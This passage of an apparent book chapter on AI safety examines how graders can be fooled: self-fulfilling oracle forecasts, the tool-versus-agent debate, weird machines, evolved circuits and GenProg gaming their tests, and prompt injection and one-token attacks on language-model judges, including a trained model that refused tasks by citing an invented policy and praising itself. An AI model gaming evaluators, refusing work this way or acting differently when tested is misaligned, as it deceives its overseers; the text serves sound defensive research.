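Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. Their oracle, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, learned to forecast each company's profit. After an erasure, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so company 20 made 6. When the forecast was public, investors and consumers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast.

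If the oracle forecasts 6 for company 20 and nobody sees it, the forecast is exactly right. If people see it, the profit is

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8,

and the forecast is too low by 1.8. A forecast x that comes true after publication has to satisfy x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5.

An oracle rewarded on its published forecasts would do best to forecast a profit of 10.5, which is 75% more than the company would earn without a forecast. Even without planning, its forecasts would rise from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and on towards 10.5, if its developers retrained it on the latest profit after each publication.

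In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. This is the intended result, since the network learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its forecasts. Someone who wants to know the actual profit still has to estimate the effect of publication. For the dam, however, the useful prediction is what would happen without a warning, and the oracle's score doesn't suffer when engineers prevent that outcome.

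The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment shows only which number this kind of training produces. The training also requires many questions, because the network learns only from erased answers. With one erasure in 100 questions, collecting 1,000 scored forecasts takes about 100,000 questions.

### The influence-diagram account

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to explain why the incentive disappears. In these diagrams, squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and round nodes for other facts about the world, and an arrow means that one thing influences another. A system has a reason to change some part of the world if arrows lead from its decision to that part and from there to its reward.

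| Arrangement | What the answer affects | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from fixed labels | The reward | The answer and a label that it can't affect |
| Scoring a published forecast | The world and the reward | The answer and the world |
| Counterfactual oracle | The world and the reward | The answer and a copy of the world where nobody reads it |

The diagram for the counterfactual oracle is a twin network, which shows the actual and imagined worlds side by side. The answer still changes the actual world, but no arrow leads from that world to the reward.

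Everitt and colleagues put theorem proving in the first row because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who reads it. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, usually belongs there too. But a price forecaster that learns from prices recorded after traders have seen its forecasts belongs in the second row, even if its developers consider it ordinary supervised learning.

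The diagrams show what a system would gain from influencing the world if it understood its situation. They reveal much less about honest mistakes or inputs designed to confuse an imperfect system.

### What the counterfactual design depends on

The real machine must also prevent the influence that the missing arrow rules out. After an erasure, the scorer holds the answer until the question resolves. If the answer contains text that exploits a bug in the scorer, or if the oracle can influence the source that reports F, the answer can affect its own score again. The scorer therefore needs the same protection as an isolated grader, and it can handle a number in a fixed format much more safely than an essay.

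The random draw needs protection too. Under the squared-error rule, an erased answer scores zero or less, while an answer that people read always scores zero. An oracle that could prevent erasures would therefore gain by doing so. Adding a large constant to the score would instead give it an incentive to cause erasures.

People also have to be able to score the question without reading the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if, after an erasure, doctors test the treatment and the scorer receives the result.

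Armstrong and O'Rourke also forbid asking a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. This condition is easy to break by accident, since an erasure leaves people without an answer. In the company example, suppose people always turn to another copy of the oracle after an erasure, and erasures are rare. Each copy has to allow for the forecast that the next copy will publish. If they all give the same answer, it must satisfy x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, so the forecast is 10.5 again, even though nobody ever scores a published answer.

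A single laboratory could enforce this rule on itself. It would be much harder to enforce if several companies sold similar oracles, since a customer who got no answer from one could go to another.

Holtman proposes a version without real erasures, so people always get an answer. The oracle models a world in which its screen stays blank, computes the answer that would best describe that world, and displays it in the real one. Because the oracle never observes what people do after a blank screen, it has to learn this from other evidence. Holtman suggests past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would have. The problem of the second oracle remains if people in the modeled world would consult one.

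### Scoring a plan before or after someone carries it out

Unlike a forecast, which may change the world as a side effect, a plan is meant to change it. One precaution is to let an AI write plans while people decide which to carry out. The grader can then score each plan by predicting its results or measuring them afterwards.

If the grader scores plans by predicting their results, the rejected plans never affect anyone, and the grader can compare thousands of plans from the same starting point. But a plan can get the highest score because it looks better than it is.

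People are bad at predicting which plan will help them more, even for small tasks. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people AI-written plans for answering maths and trivia questions. Participants saw two plans for each question, chose the one they expected to help more, and then usually followed one of the two, picked at random. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. AI judges and an AI agent that carried out the plans itself also identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time.

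Each plan had only about seven trial runs, so some of the disagreement may come from noise in measuring which plan was better. But participants also did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, and that comparison doesn't depend on the same measurement. Some flaws showed up only in use. In one popular plan, the user had to find the home country of the Auckland Aces' sport with a single search, which led one user to an irrelevant page. The less popular plan split the search in two, and everyone who followed it got the right answer.

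Research ideas show a similar gap. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from either human experts or a language model. Reviewers' scores fell significantly more after execution for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness before execution (6.00 against 4.83) but lower afterwards (4.13 against 4.78), though the later difference was not statistically significant.

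Selection may account for part of such a drop, because choosing the plan with the highest forecast favours plans that the grader has overrated. Suppose the true values of 1,000 plans follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with the same spread. The winning plan will have a forecast of about 96 on average but a true value of about 73. Half of its apparent gain over the average plan is error, though 73 is still well above 50.

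Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. By the pool-size formula, a big enough search will almost certainly return a plan that scores well because of such an error, whatever the plan's true value.

Measuring a plan's results afterwards avoids errors of prediction, but people have to live with the effects of each plan they test. It can also be far too slow. Everitt and colleagues mention a plan to keep the climate healthy for 100 years, which would take a century to score. A plan can also improve the measurement without improving the outcome being measured. For example, a hospital could reduce its recorded infections by testing fewer patients.

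A single result is also hard to interpret without a comparison. For research funding, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the project the oracle recommends and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. Hiding which project is which would help, since researchers might work harder on the recommended one and judges might rate it more kindly. Even then, a bad recommendation could cause harm before the oracle received a low score.

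### The debate over tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of AI. He argued that it had neglected the difference between agents and tools. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives.

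Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky distinguished such a tool from an oracle trapped in a box. He argued that a tool isn't trying to maximise anything when it displays its results, so there would be "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation".

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) objected that "show the user a plan" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a program. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions. To be useful, a tool has to choose what to tell people, so it needs some standard for a good explanation.

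Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how that standard could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast come true. If the designers rewarded good outcomes instead of accurate explanations, the tool might tell people something false that led them to act in ways that earned the reward.

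A comment in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* replies that this example still describes an agent, because a proper tool would choose the best treatment and then present it, without choosing the presentation for its effect on the patient.

I think the debate depends mainly on what the program predicts, which a commenter asked about in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The program could predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if it prints a certain text. If it predicts only the effects of actions, it would compare treatments and wouldn't consider a frightening message, which isn't a treatment. A tool that predicts the effects of its text would count the message's effect on the patient as part of the plan, which brings back self-fulfilling answers. Karnofsky's design is much safer if programmers can keep the two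 kinds of prediction separate. They can in route planning, but it is less clear that they could in a large neural network that learns to produce whatever advice earns approval.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by Gwern Branwen, argues that people won't be content with tool AIs. If a human's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed, so competitors will remove the human. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. And an agent that is free to do nothing can always behave like a tool, so in principle it should never do worse.

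Events have largely supported the prediction about demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them, and the coding agents discussed earlier are examples. But this demand doesn't show whether tools are safe, which is what Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

Branwen also objects on safety grounds, using Karnofsky's example of Google Maps. The program doesn't control any cars, but when many drivers follow its directions, they change the traffic it predicts. A quiet side street can become congested because the program recommended it to many drivers. Branwen also expects people to check a tool's advice less carefully the more they trust it.

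### When the best plan is a dangerous one

A plan can be dangerous even if the system that wrote it has no goals of its own. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac imagines a very capable language model that has no memory and only answers questions. A user asks how to get many paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that asks the model for ideas, has it write a program for each, and runs all the programs.

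The model has found an effective answer that happens to create an agent as soon as somebody runs it, even though the model hasn't tried to become one. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong made the related argument that a tool AI has to find the best use of its owner's resources, including itself, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge.

Forbidding this particular answer may not help much. In Veedrac's story, a model forbidden to call itself suggests calling a different model. A model allowed only to advise on running a paperclip factory helps invent self-replicating machines, which somebody could later misuse. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from extremely effective answers, and that agents are only one way of carrying them out.

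A critical comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* complains that the essay presents an intuition as an argument. The commenter also rejects the idea that a system's agency is unrelated to its power to optimise. The essay's conclusion seems too broad. A physicist could use enormous computing power to calculate a constant to twenty decimal places, and the result would still be a harmless number. The risk depends on how much an answer can express and on what people do with it. A script, for example, can do almost anything that the computer running it can do, while a route on a map leaves little room for surprises.

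A larger space of plans also contains more plans that the evaluator would wrongly approve. If a planner searches for the plan the evaluator will rate highest, finding the evaluator's mistakes is a good strategy, even when the evaluator is a careful person whom the planner can't influence in any other way. Asking for only three plans doesn't solve this, because the planner may have searched through millions to choose them.

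Developers could instead try to train a planner to pursue the real goal, so that it would have reason to avoid plans that merely look good. But they would have to judge its behaviour during training, and mistakes in those judgments could teach it a slightly wrong goal. Either approach can work with imperfect judges, as long as the planner can't find or exploit their remaining mistakes.

In Veedrac's story, the user reads the script, sees that it would run commands nobody has specified, and decides not to run it. Veedrac concedes that this makes a system without goals safer than an agent, because an intelligent agent that wanted the script to run would have made refusing much harder.

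## When reading a candidate amounts to running it

Veedrac's user could read the script and then decide not to run it. A grading program can't fully separate reading from running, because its next step often depends on what it has just read. Whoever writes the file therefore controls part of what the program does. How much they control depends on the file's format and the program that reads it.

### From a single letter to free prose

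The table lists the main formats in rough order of expressiveness.

| Format | What the grader does with it | What the candidate can cause |
|---|---|---|
| A letter from a list | Compares it with the permitted letters | One of a few known outcomes |
| A bounded number | Checks the range and calculates with it | Any result the calculation can give, including odd ones at the extremes |
| A fixed record | Splits it into fields and checks each one | Unusual combinations of valid fields |
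| A proof | Applies fixed rules to every step | A long calculation, or a false "valid" if the checker has a bug |
| A program | Runs it | Anything the sandbox permits |
| A changed computer environment | Runs its own tools inside it | Changes in how those tools behave |
| Free prose | Has a person or a language model interpret it | Anything the reader can be persuaded to do |

When each candidate is a letter from a list, developers can test the grader on every possible candidate before the search begins. They need to be more careful when candidates are numbers. In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier's deck, and a simulator scored each design by the forces on the aircraft and pilot. Lehman and colleagues report that some designs produced a force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to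 zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. Checking that the force was within a valid range would have prevented this.

A record's fields can each be valid and still cause trouble in combination. Another team in the same collection evolved simulated soft robots in a simulator that set its time step based on a robot's number of cells. The search found robots with very few cells, which made the time steps so coarse that a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the correction pushed the robot along. Each robot was a permitted design, but its cell count also determined how precisely it was tested.

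A long candidate can't necessarily make the grader do more than a short one. A proof can have millions of lines, but the checker performs only a few kinds of operations on each, whereas a ten-line program can tell the computer to do almost anything. A changed environment can give the candidate even more control over grading, because it can include the tools the grader uses to run and inspect the program.

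Free prose comes last in the table because a person or a language model has no fixed set of responses to it. But it is harmless to a program that only counts its words, so a format's place depends on who or what reads it.

### Input as a kind of program

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a research effort created by Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson. It treats a program's inputs as a language and studies how much computing power it takes to read them. Sergey Bratus, one of its leading researchers, told Dark Reading that code for handling complex data is indistinguishable from a machine that runs the data, "making any input a program".

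In the programming language C, for example, some output functions take a piece of text and fill in its placeholders. If a program passes untrusted text to such a function, whoever wrote the text can include placeholders that read or write the program's memory. A grader that printed a candidate's chosen file name this way would be running instructions from the file name.

Dullien makes the idea precise in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). A programmer has in mind an intended machine, with certain states and moves between them. The actual program imitates that machine on a computer with far more possible states. If a bug or a hardware fault puts the computer into a state that corresponds to nothing in the intended machine, the program keeps processing input, but with effects that nobody planned. Each new input then works as an instruction to an accidental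 computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the original program's security guarantees.

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. Anyone who sends the right password gets the secret, and the server then deletes the pair. The attacker may flip one bit of the server's memory at a time they choose. Dullien wrote two versions of the server that behave identically when nothing goes wrong.

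One version keeps its entries in a linked list, where each entry holds a password, a secret and the location of the next entry. The attacker stores a few entries around the victim's, then flips a bit so that one location is off by one. The server now reads the attacker's secret as a password and the victim's password as a location. When the attacker withdraws this false entry, the server updates the list and overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the victim's secret, even though the server ran only its own instructions.

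The other version keeps all the pairs in a plain array and searches it from start to finish. This is slower but simpler, and it leaves the attacker nothing useful to program. Dullien proves that whatever the attacker achieves by flipping a bit, they could also achieve without the flip in at most 10,000 extra exchanges, a small number compared with the more than four billion possible passwords.

A weird machine needs a fault to get started, which in this example was the flipped bit. Input to a faultless program can steer it only between states that the programmer intended. But faults are common enough to matter, and they turn up in formats that look passive. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) mentions weird machines in the ELF format for executable files and in the data that programs use to handle errors.

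### The simplest format that will do

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, recommend using the simplest input format that does the job, and a parser (the part of a program that reads input) no more powerful than that format requires. Their slogan is "Starve the Turing beast", which refers to the Turing machine, the standard model of a computer that can run any program.

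They rank formats by the machine needed to recognize valid input. The simplest formats, such as a date written as eight digits, need only a machine with a small, fixed number of states. If brackets can be nested to any depth, the parser needs a growing stack to remember which ones are still open. Formats are harder still to recognize when one part determines the structure of another, such as a field that gives the length of the text after it. The hardest formats can describe any computation, and no parser can reliably separate their valid inputs from the invalid ones. The C placeholders are near the simple end of this ranking, so an exact check that rejects any text containing one is easy to write.

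Much less can go wrong when a grader takes a short list of numbers as plain digits than when it opens a spreadsheet containing the same numbers.

Simplicity also helps when two programs read the same candidate. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues trace input bugs to checks too weak to establish what the program assumes about its input, and to components that interpret the same input differently. Sassaman and colleagues give an example of differing interpretations, involving the certificate authorities that vouch for the owners of websites. An attacker could request a certificate for a name made up of PayPal's address, a null character and the attacker's own domain. The authority would read the whole name and sign the certificate because the name ended in the attacker's domain. Some browsers stopped reading at the null character, so they accepted the certificate as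 PayPal's.

The same thing can happen if a grader approves a candidate after reading it one way and the user's software then reads it another way. Sassaman and colleagues note that for complex formats, no general method can determine whether two parsers always agree. A grader can avoid this problem by writing out a fresh copy of what it parsed and passing on only that copy. Comparator's export step defeated the malformed number in Hanson's false Lean proof this way.

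Grading systems often unpack a candidate, build it, run it and read the results in separate stages, so output passes from one stage to the next many times. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) argues that chaining two stages can create a weird machine even if each is correct on its own, because the second stage treats the first's output as trusted input.

### What undecidability rules out

No checker can inspect every program and correctly determine whether it is harmless, which makes grading programs much harder. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no checker can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, a question known as the halting problem. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so either answer would be wrong.

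The same limit applies to questions about harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program deletes the grader's answer file. We could then take any program that leaves files alone and add a final line that deletes the answer file. The new program deletes the file only if the original stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all of them. It doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the program is under 100 lines long.

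These results still allow many practical checks. A checker can be completely reliable if it is allowed to reject some harmless programs. For example, it could refuse every program that contains a file-handling command, provided the language offers no other way to reach files. A grader can also prevent harm without predicting it, by running the program where it has no permission to delete anything.

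A grader can also enforce a time limit. It can find out whether a program stops within ten seconds by running it for ten seconds, even though no method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. The limit must be on elapsed time, because GenProg's sleeping programs used no processor time.

The halting problem concerns machines with unlimited memory. Every real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle follow a program until it stops or repeats a state. This rarely helps in practice, because even 100 bytes of memory have more than 10²⁴⁰ possible states.

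Sassaman and colleagues argue that when a format's validity is undecidable, engineers can't get even a good-enough approximation. This is too strong for everyday use, where a checker might be right about nearly every program that people actually write. It is fairer when a large search selects the programs, because the search tends to find the checker's rare mistakes.

### What blind search has found

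A search can find unexpected routes to a high score even without a clever attacker. Researchers who evolved circuits and programs through random variation saw this long before language models could write code. Their cases differ in whether the candidate interfered with the measurement or only exploited something the researchers had overlooked.

In Thompson (1997), *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, using cells that react within billionths of a second. Starting from 50 random strings, 5,000 generations of breeding produced a circuit that did this perfectly. Only 32 cells seemed to matter, and some of those had no wired path to the output. The circuit worked less well when Thompson held the cells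 without a path at fixed values, so they probably influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Thompson reset the chip before each trial and shuffled the test tones, and this circuit told them apart without interfering with the measurement. It used physics that a human designer would have ignored. Thompson also corrected a weakness in the scoring formula. Without the correction, small irregularities in the measurement would have rewarded useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output, and the search would have got stuck on them.

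*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for circuits of ten transistors that would oscillate at 25 kHz. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Because oscillation rarely arises by chance, the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Some circuits scored well by picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds while the grader sampled them.

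The radio circuits didn't interfere with the measurement either. The grader correctly measured a signal that the circuit hadn't generated, so the test was weak. The circuits also show a limit of rescoring a suspect candidate in a clean environment, because a radio circuit would lose its high score in a room without computers even though it had never tampered with anything.

In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path for current to ground, and stopped working when it was unplugged. These candidates used the instrument as a component, but its readings were accurate as long as it stayed connected.

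GenProg's deletion of the target files is the one clear case of tampering among these. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's creators, describes a subtler case, in which PHP's test program and GenProg's wrapper around it decoded an error number differently. This mismatch alone meant that a program that always crashed would count as passing, and GenProg found such a program.

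Other GenProg candidates shut down the program that had started them, or used so much memory that the operating system sometimes killed GenProg. Some sent developers so much email that Amazon, whose computers GenProg was using, warned the team that they looked like spammers. Weimer suggests first checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes would pass a test. These checks take little effort and would have caught several of GenProg's false repairs.

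GenProg did not need to understand its tests to do any of this. It mostly deleted, copied and rearranged existing code. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, report that about 30% of random changes to source code do no harm. A search can therefore make many changes to the original program without breaking it.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a case in which an isolated test measured candidates' behavior correctly, but the candidates behaved differently elsewhere. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested every mutant in isolation and removed the faster ones. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to recognize them and stop copying themselves during the test. When Ofria randomized the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks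 only some of the time, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such surprises happen. It does show that random variation and a score can be enough to produce them.

### What a guarantee costs

The more a format can express, the less developers can guarantee about every candidate written in it. If an answer has 20 bits, they can run every possible answer through the grader in about 17 minutes at a thousand per second. With 64 bits, this would take more than half a million years even at a million per second. For a larger but simple format, developers can instead prove once that the parser handles every input correctly. For arbitrary programs, they mostly have to rely on confining the program while it runs.

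But a restricted format also excludes good candidates. Thompson explains that human designers divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts interact, because otherwise they couldn't work out what it would do. Without those limits, the search found a remarkably small circuit, but it was hard to explain, and its score fell by about 7% on a different region of the chip from the one where it had evolved. Bird and Layzell likewise say that constraints would make the circuits easier to understand but would lose any advantages of unconventional designs.

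The designers of a format can sometimes guarantee one important property without constraining the others. Thompson's chip had only one-way internal connections, so none of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings could damage it, and Thompson didn't have to check any of them for safety. The one-way connections didn't prevent stray influences between unconnected cells.

Proof-carrying code requires the producer of a program to attach a proof that the program obeys a stated contract. The user's computer checks the proof before or while the program runs. It only has to check a proof, not find one, so undecidability is no obstacle. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) shows that weird machines can still arise if the proof leaves out something the real machine can do, for example with its memory. A search that accepts only programs with such proofs also rejects every good program whose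 producer can't prove it safe.

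## Graders that read language

Free prose is the hardest format to make safe because a grader has to interpret it to score it. A sandbox can keep a candidate away from the grader's files, memory and network connection, but the grader still has to read the candidate and can be influenced by it.

SplitBench's trusted judge usually makes a fixed comparison that the candidate can't alter. A language model used as a judge instead receives the marking instructions, any reference answer and the candidate as one sequence of text. All of that text affects the model's output, so the candidate can change how its grader behaves even if it can't modify anything. Labels can mark where the candidate begins and ends, but they only work if the model has learned to follow them.

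Developers use language models as judges where no program can check the work, for example to compare chatbots or to reward a model in training. In the BenchJack study, Wang and colleagues list commands aimed at these judges among eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks.

### Narrow answers don't protect the verdict

Developers can limit a judge's answer to one label or score, much as a low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list. This protects whatever uses the judge's output, because a judge that can only print a number from 0 to 9 can't pass malicious instructions on to other software. But a candidate can still be selected by manipulating the judge into giving it a 9, so developers have to restrict what the judge reads to protect the verdict.

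*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. It studies Jev, a commercial model that reads a description of a case and returns only a probability, an option or a score. Earlier researchers found that commands inserted into the input steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target. Wang, Chi and Jiang used arguments instead. A language model wrote up to ten comments of at most 400 characters, each labelled as external. A second model rejected any comment that stated a new fact about the case, contradicted the record, demanded an answer or claimed authority.

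The comments could still reinterpret a fact, add a step of reasoning, suggest another reading of the criterion or argue that a wrong answer was a better fit. In one example, a sarcastic review called something "best enjoyed by frat boys". Two comments presented this as praise, and Jev changed its rating from negative to neutral.

The ban on new facts matters because new information may justify a different decision. An earlier attack, JevOut, succeeded on 56.6% of Jev's correct decisions. The rate fell to 10.9% after an independent check removed the successes that added facts or broke another rule.

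The comments added no new facts, but they overturned 75 of 216 correct decisions (34.7%), and the same check confirmed 65 of these reversals. On five other models, the comments overturned 47–67% of correct decisions. Jev was most vulnerable when it had to judge a long story as a whole, with a confirmed rate of 59.7%, compared with 17.6% for yes-or-no questions. On a subset of cases, using a stronger model to write the comments raised the confirmed rate from 34% to 58%.

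These comments came from third parties, but a candidate that explains its own answer can make the same kinds of arguments. The attack also used Jev's probabilities as feedback and needed about 14 queries per success. A search that learns from its scores gets similar feedback.

### Instructions inside a candidate

The simplest attack on a judge is to insert text telling it what to answer. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites evidence that instructions hidden in submitted papers raise the ratings that language-model reviewers give. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes JudgeDeceiver, which writes the inserted text automatically. It adjusts the text until the judge picks the response that contains it, wherever that response appears in the list, and keeps the wording natural enough to avoid detection. The attacker controls one response and doesn't know the others.

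*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) measured how often such attacks work on seven fairly recent models. An attacking model had seven rounds to find one piece of text that would earn a good verdict on many different questions without answering any of them. The researchers ran 18 of these searches for each judge and layout, then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions. When the judges marked school maths answers as right or wrong, the attacks succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 91% against the much smaller Qwen3-8b. The successful texts typically repeated the desired verdict and claimed that someone had already validated the answer, or that the judge had to accept it.

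Comparing two responses was much safer, with attacks succeeding less than 10% of the time for most models. This was partly because the attacker didn't know whether its text would appear first or second, so a text that always favoured one position could win at most half the time.

When the judges gave marks out of ten, some attacks exploited the program that extracted the mark from the judge's reply. The program took the first number in square brackets, so an attack could succeed by getting the judge to quote a 10, even if the judge then gave a 1. Taking the last number instead greatly reduced the typical success rate.

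### Answers with nothing in them

Some judges reward candidate answers that contain neither an instruction nor an argument. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same reply to every request. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular chatbot benchmark, was 86.5%.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. While they were training a model, it began to reply with only "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding these replies even though it compared each one with the correct answer. They then tried ten such replies on other judges. GPT-4o accepted a reply of punctuation alone up to 35% of the time, and two large open models accepted "Thought process:" 60–90% of the time.

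*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search for such replies. It used each judge's own predictions to generate short, ordinary texts and kept those that turned a "no" into a "yes". In 22 of the 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four question sets, more than 90% of wrong answers were accepted with at least one text in the pool. The median text worked only 30.3% of the time by itself, so much of the danger came from having many to try. The single word "Okay," got Qwen3-30B to accept between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the question set.

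These figures come from replacing the whole answer with the attack text, which a person would notice at once. When Li and colleagues added the text to a real but incorrect solution, the attack worked 58.1% of the time on Omni-Judge, 27.5% on a small Llama model and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges. These rates are a better guide when someone will later read the candidates, and they are still high enough to matter in a large pool of them.

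A judge that accepts "Okay," as an answer is a weak test, but it is closer to tampering when an answer contains a command and the judge follows it.

### Text tuned to a judge's habits

Training can teach a model to exploit a judge even when nobody asks it to. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained other models to earn high scores from those judges.

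When the small judges gave a mark without reasoning first, the trained models eventually earned almost perfect marks from them, while the models' marks from gpt-oss-120b fell. Comparing the two sets of marks exposed this familiar failure. When the small judges had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, marks from both rose together, which looked like real improvement.

But the best-scoring model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had mostly learned to avoid doing the tasks. In one case, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits worth changing. The model refused, citing an invented policy against writing essays, added a line that appeared to end its response, and then wrote a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected. Their instructions to the judge already warned against such tricks, and rewriting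 the instructions several more times didn't help.

The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the model scored 89.6%, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Models trained from two other starting points did not do as well, so training doesn't always produce a strategy this effective. But when it does, high scores from a second judge are poor evidence of quality.

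### Marking the candidate as data

The simplest defence is to tell the judge that the candidate is material to assess, not a source of instructions. OpenAI's model specification gives the results of software tools "no authority", so Gros and Gleave expected judges to be safer if they received the candidate as a tool result. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against four of their judges on the maths task. In every column, the marking instructions were in a separate system message, which models should give the most weight.

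| Judge | No extra protection | Warning not to trust the candidate | Candidate as tool result | Tool result and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |

Across all models and tasks, presenting the candidate as a tool result clearly raised attack success in 29 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in 1. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn during training to trust tools because search results and program outputs are usually right. A plain warning almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4, but adding warnings clearly helped in only 7 of 42 comparisons and made attacks more successful in 3. Developers therefore have to test a warning on their own judge and task.

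Warnings and markers also worked only moderately well against arguments. Four such defences blocked 41–57% of the known attacks on Jev. When Wang, Chi and Jiang let the attacking model search for attacks again with each defence in place, the number of successful attacks fell by only 24–38%.

### Giving the judge less to read

A program can safely extract a number or a multiple-choice letter from a candidate and pass only that to the judge. Prose is harder to reduce. A language model that extracts the main points of an essay has to read the essay, so an instruction in the essay can target the extractor instead of the judge. A free-text field passed to the judge can also contain a misleading argument.

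*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a milder version for grant applications. Software converts each application to a standard form before a model scores it, and the evaluation records suspected attempts to insert instructions. The conversion can remove text hidden in the formatting, but the applicant's visible arguments still reach the model.

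Filtering the text helps some judges much more than others. Li and colleagues removed every attack text that contained special symbols, role labels or words such as "answer" and "correct". The attacks' success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B, because attacks using ordinary words also worked on it.

Wang, Chi and Jiang obtained a much stronger guarantee by leaving out the untrusted text. Their defence has the model decide again without the outsiders' comments and uses that decision. It necessarily blocked all 75 attacks that had succeeded against Jev, because the final decision no longer depends on the comments. However, a comment pointing out a real mistake also has no effect unless a trusted reviewer takes it up.

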